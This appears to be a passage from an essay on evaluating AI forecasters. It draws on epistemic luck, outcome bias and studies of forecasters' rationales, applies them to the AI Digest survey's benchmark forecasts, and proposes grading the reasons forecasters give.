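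The scarcest data in AI forecasting are separate time periods. Jensen had at least ten years of returns for every fund, and Fama and French had 273 months. The AI Digest survey is only in its second year, and a straight line fits any two points perfectly, so there is no way to estimate the random error. Even after four editions, a simulation that drew whole years at random with replacement would have only 35 different combinations.

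## Right answers and wrong reasons in forecasters' explanations

Scores from two or three years can't show who would forecast AI well at a different pace of progress. But many forecasters also explain their numbers, which gives us more to check. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance has made one claim. If she adds that companies will adopt a certain training method and that the method will help most with programming, she has made two more, and either could be false even if the event happens.

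### True by accident

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Luck* uses that term for the ways a person can hold a true belief by accident. For example, an optimist may believe it won't rain, despite forecasts of heavy rain all day, and turn out to be right.

People with good reasons can also be right by luck. Pritchard (2015), in *Anti-luck epistemology and the Gettier problem*, discusses a farmer who sees what looks like a sheep and concludes that there is a sheep in the field. He is looking at a hairy dog, but a sheep is standing out of sight behind it. His belief is true, but if the sheep had wandered off, he would have believed the same thing and been wrong. On Pritchard's account, a true belief is lucky if the person could easily have formed a false belief on the same basis, and *safe* if not.

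A forecaster who expects fast progress out of habit is like the optimist, because the habit would have produced the same forecast before a slowdown. Someone who extends a trend is harder to classify. She would also have been wrong if the trend had broken, but Pritchard argues that this alone doesn't count against a belief, since that standard would rule out most of what people know by generalising from experience. Her classification depends on how easily the trend could have broken, which is usually what forecasters disagree about.

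Some kinds of luck do not undermine a forecast. Someone who happened to read about Google's Minerva model just before forecasting MATH scores in 2022 was lucky to see the news, but a high forecast based on it was well founded. Pritchard calls this evidential luck and considers it compatible with knowledge.

Philosophers still disagree about what luck is. In *The Epistemic Analysis of Luck*, Stoutenburg credits Jennifer Lackey with a powerful counterexample to Pritchard's account. The larger difficulty in judging forecasters is that nobody can observe what would have happened if investors had lost interest in AI in 2024. Forecasters' written reasons help a little, because we can ask what those reasons would have led them to predict in that case.

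### Judging a decision by its result

People find it hard to judge reasons separately from results. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, asked 20 undergraduates to rate 15 medical decisions from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a doctor decided to operate on a 55-year-old man with chest pain. The operation would relieve the pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. The students rated the same decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died.

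Across all the matched cases, success raised the rating by 0.70 on average. This is *outcome bias*, letting a result affect one's judgment of a decision when the result has no bearing on how good the decision was. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings showed the bias. Four of the eight said they had ignored the outcomes, but all four had given higher ratings after successes.

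The students might have suspected that the doctor knew something they didn't. So in another experiment, 40 people rated choices between simple gambles after reading that a fair roulette wheel settled each gamble and that the person choosing had no extra information. One man turned down a guaranteed $200 for an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, his choice scored 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated the medical experiment with 692 people online and found the effect again.

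Baron and Hershey accept that a result is fair evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. That is our position with most AI forecasts. If someone gave a 90% chance to an event that happened, she may have known something we don't. We have to infer less from the result when she has written down more of her reasoning.

### Correct predictions of extreme events

Denrell and Fang (2010) argue in *Predicting the Next Big Thing* that a correct prediction almost nobody else made may be evidence of poor judgment, even though it looks like especially good evidence of skill. They support this with a formal model, two laboratory experiments and the *Wall Street Journal*'s survey of economic forecasters.

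*“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) describes survey data in which the analyst who correctly predicted the most unusual outcomes (six) had the worst overall record. This analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others. Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, was one of the few to foresee a rise in inflation. He credited his forecast to a visit to a Californian maker of $250 jeans that couldn't keep up with demand. He had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55 in the two previous periods.

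NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that extreme outcomes are rare, so people who use all the available information seldom predict them, while those who overreact to a single sign predict them often. In a made-up example, an extreme outcome occurs in 5% of quarters.

| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Quarters in which they predict an extreme outcome | 1% | 20% |
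| Share of those predictions that come true | 50% | 10% |
| Correct extreme predictions per 1,000 quarters | 5 | 20 |
| False alarms per 1,000 quarters | 5 | 180 |

The careful forecaster's extreme predictions are five times as reliable, but the bold one makes four times as many correct ones. If 30% of forecasters are bold, someone who has made one correct extreme prediction has a 63% chance of being bold, and someone who has made two has an 87% chance. If only 10% are bold, the chance after one correct prediction is 31%.

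The survey data covered only three years, according to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, so they too come from a small number of economic conditions. The formal model and the experiments don't depend on those years.

The argument depends on extreme outcomes being rare, and on AI benchmarks they haven't been. The forecast from Hypermind's crowd was so far below the 2022 result on MATH that a forecast of 85%, which would have looked absurd in 2021, would have been closer. When the consensus is too low year after year, people who make bold predictions will have better records, even if they overreact to everything they read.

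So we can't assume that someone who correctly predicted a jump in benchmark scores is a poor forecaster. The argument applies better to a single celebrated prediction, such as Eric Schmidt's about AI and mathematics. To judge that prediction, we'd need to know how many other dramatic predictions Schmidt made and how many came true. The argument also applies to quantities that the consensus hasn't underestimated. In the 2025 survey, a few people expected more than 5% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but the figure was 0.625%.

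### What accurate forecasters write

Psychologists have looked for signs of skill in forecasters' explanations. In *Forecasting the Accuracy of Forecasters from Properties of Forecasting Rationales*, Karvetski, Meinel and colleagues (2022) used software to measure the use of *comparison classes* (similar past cases that show how often something happens) and *dialectical complexity* (weighing considerations that point in different directions). Asked whether North Korea would launch a medium-range missile in the summer of 2019, one person wrote that Kim Jong Un seeks attention when he feels ignored. Another began to form a comparison class by noting that the last known launch of that kind was in 2017.

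The first study covered 485 people recruited online, who wrote 27,507 explanations in a 2019 tournament. The second used 69,263 explanations from the Good Judgment Project. Each of that study's 1,948 records covered one forecaster's work in one year.

| Feature of the explanations | Correlation with accuracy, 2019 tournament | Correlation with accuracy, Good Judgment Project |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | 0.18 | 0.32 |
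| Dialectical complexity | 0.20 | 0.28 |

These relationships are real but modest, and even the largest accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in accuracy. If the use of comparison classes and accuracy both follow bell curves, the forecaster who uses more comparison classes would be the more accurate of two about 60% of the time. That is useful for screening a large group but not for settling whether superforecasters or AI experts understand AI better.

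The relationships could also partly reflect a lean toward expecting little change. Someone who asks how often such things have happened before will usually lean that way, and that alone would have improved her score in the Good Judgment Project, where the status quo usually held. In the 2019 tournament, accurate forecasters also wrote more about the past and slightly less about the future. The same habits might make forecasts about AI less accurate. In 2025, a forecaster who asked how many Millennium Prize Problems a machine had solved would have found none, while one who asked how quickly earlier benchmarks had risen once scores began to climb would have found a reason to expect fast progress. Software that detects a comparison class can't assess whether the forecaster chose a good one.

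### The reasons behind AI forecasts

In the 2025 AI Digest survey, a few dozen respondents explained their benchmark forecasts. The median forecast for the hacking test Cybench was 20 points too low. Many of these respondents thought AI companies would avoid publishing high scores, which would suggest that a model could carry out cyberattacks and would bring scrutiny. Epoch AI's analyst concludes that they overestimated this reluctance. Someone who made that mistake may still have judged the models' abilities correctly, but would get the same forecasting score as someone who thought the models were weak.

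On SWE-Bench Verified, respondents argued that reasoning models suit programming, that companies train specifically for this test, and that scores usually rise quickly once they start to climb. Epoch AI's analyst judged all of this broadly right, but the median forecast of 88% was seven points too high. Flaws in the test don't seem to explain the shortfall, since the models Epoch AI had run had together solved 87% of the problems at least once. The analyst thinks the shortfall might even have been due to chance.

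That verdict is generous, because the claim that scores usually rise quickly implies that this one would approach its ceiling, and by the end of 2025 it hadn't. But the analyst already knew that the forecasts had missed, so ordinary outcome bias would have made the verdict harsher.

Respondents who expected OpenAI to leave its danger rating for biological, chemical and nuclear weapons unchanged made a different mistake. Many argued that AI would struggle to devise truly new threats, and Epoch AI's analyst thinks they were right. But the rating would also rise if a model gave meaningful help to people with only basic training, and they didn't expect that.

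Todd's reasons were more accurate than his numbers. In March 2025, he argued that four drivers of progress would keep working through 2028: pretraining (learning from large amounts of text), reinforcement learning (practice with rewards), giving models more time to think, and building software that lets them act as agents. He reports that all four have worked so far, but about half of the figures he gave for the end of 2026 were too low. His reasoning also failed on mathematics, where he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights.

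| Forecast and reason | Mechanism | Size of its effect | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench: companies won't publish high scores | Mostly wrong | Overestimated | Too low |
| SWE-Bench Verified: the test suits reasoning models and companies train for it | Broadly right | Overestimated | Too high |
| AI revenue: it will double or triple | Right | Underestimated | Too low |
| Weapons rating: AI won't devise new threats | Right but incomplete | Not stated | Too low |
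| Todd: four drivers will keep working | Right so far | Underestimated | Often too low |
| Todd: new mathematics is much harder than test problems | Mostly wrong | Overestimated | Too low |

The second column comes closest to measuring understanding, and the third can reveal a lean. A forecaster who names the right causes but consistently expects too little from them leans toward slow progress and knows more about AI than her score suggests.

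Todd's four drivers are weaker evidence of understanding than they first appear, though. He expected all four to continue, and they did. As with the four AI questions in 2022, the record therefore can't show whether he could have told a driver that would last from one that would stall. Someone who assumed that everything in AI keeps working would have given the same list. Todd's claim is also vague, because he didn't say how much a driver must contribute to count as working.

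None of the six forecasts in the table shows epistemic luck, or being right for the wrong reason, partly because people look for reasons when a forecast fails but seldom when it succeeds. The survey offers a likely example. Some of the lower SWE-Bench forecasts started from a record of 55%, which was out of date after OpenAI announced o3. Because the median forecast was too high, this mistake may have brought some respondents closer to the correct answer.

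The median forecast on RE-Bench was almost exactly right. People who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 mostly relied on past rates of improvement. They often didn't say which data they had used, and different extrapolations gave different answers, so we can't tell which of them had a sound method.

### Scoring the reasons

Organisers could learn more by asking forecasters to split each prediction into claims that someone can check later. For Cybench, they might have asked how likely it was that some model could score 80%, and how likely a company was to publish such a score if it had one.

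Suppose one forecaster gives a 90% chance that a model will be able to score 80%, and a 33% chance that a company will publish the score if so. Another gives 33% and 90%. Both therefore put the chance of a published score of 80% at about 30%. A company then publishes such a score, so each forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.49 on the overall question. The first gets 0.01 on capability and 0.45 on publication, and the second gets the reverse. Their overall scores are the same, even though the first understood the models and the second understood the companies. If no company had published a score, the organisers would have needed an outside test to settle the capability question.

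Dividing predictions into separate claims also provides more data from each period, especially if some claims, such as those about what companies will publish or how a regulator will respond, depend little on the general pace of AI.

Some reasons can't be expressed as a probability, so graders have to read them. Baron and Hershey's students showed that telling graders to ignore the outcome isn't enough, so grading should be finished before the outcome is known. Graders also shouldn't see the forecaster's name or final number, because a grader who expects fast progress may give high marks to anyone who agrees.

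Graders can find many errors before the outcome is known. In January 2025, they could have seen that a SWE-Bench forecast started from an old record, or that an argument about the weapons rating covered only one of the two ways it could rise. A few respondents predicted RE-Bench scores above 1.82, the maximum implied by the survey's own notes. Graders could also have recognised good work early, such as Steinhardt's 2022 calculation that existing methods could already reach about 74% on MMLU, which was correct when he made it regardless of the following year's results.

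The grades also need testing. If forecasters with high grades are more accurate than those with low grades in a year of fast progress, but less accurate in a slow year, the graders were rewarding a lean toward fast progress. This test requires data from several periods, so grading written reasons reduces the shortage of data but doesn't remove it.

Careful explanations also take time. *The rationale shaped hole at the heart of forecasting* notes that nearly all tournaments ask at least 30 questions, because they need that many to identify the best forecasters statistically. At ten hours each, 30 questions would take 300 hours. Organisers could instead ask for full reasoning on three or four questions and only a number on the rest.

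### Reasons that mislead

A forecaster may choose a number by instinct and then write an argument to fit it. Even honest forecasters may describe their thinking poorly. In the last year of the Good Judgment Project, forecasters ticked a box if they had considered a comparison class. Their answers had a correlation of only 0.29 with what software found in their explanations, and predicted accuracy less than half as well as the software's findings did (0.15 compared with 0.33).

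Asking forecasters for their reasons before their numbers might help. Organisers could also ask how a forecast would change if one of the reasons turned out to be false. A respondent who expected a low Cybench score because companies would stay silent should raise her forecast if she learns that they will publish everything. If she doesn't raise it, she didn't base her forecast on that reason.

Graders may also mistake fluent writing for insight. Karvetski and colleagues describe an experiment in which the Good Judgment Project judged some forecasters on how well their explanations followed its guidelines, instead of on accuracy. These forecasters wrote about 21 more words per explanation, but their accuracy improved by only 0.04 standard deviations, whereas working in a team improved accuracy by 0.18. Organisers who reward good explanations may mostly get longer ones. Language models make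 it easier to mistake fluency for insight, since they can write a polished case for any forecast. Reducing each explanation to a plain list of claims before grading would remove some of the advantage of style.

Conversely, a good forecaster may be unable to explain her success. Satopää and colleagues attributed half of the superforecasters' advantage over untrained individuals to lower random error, which no single explanation would show. Someone who makes fewer careless errors may write the same ordinary paragraph as everyone else on each question. Her accuracy over many questions and several periods is better evidence of skill than any one explanation she writes.
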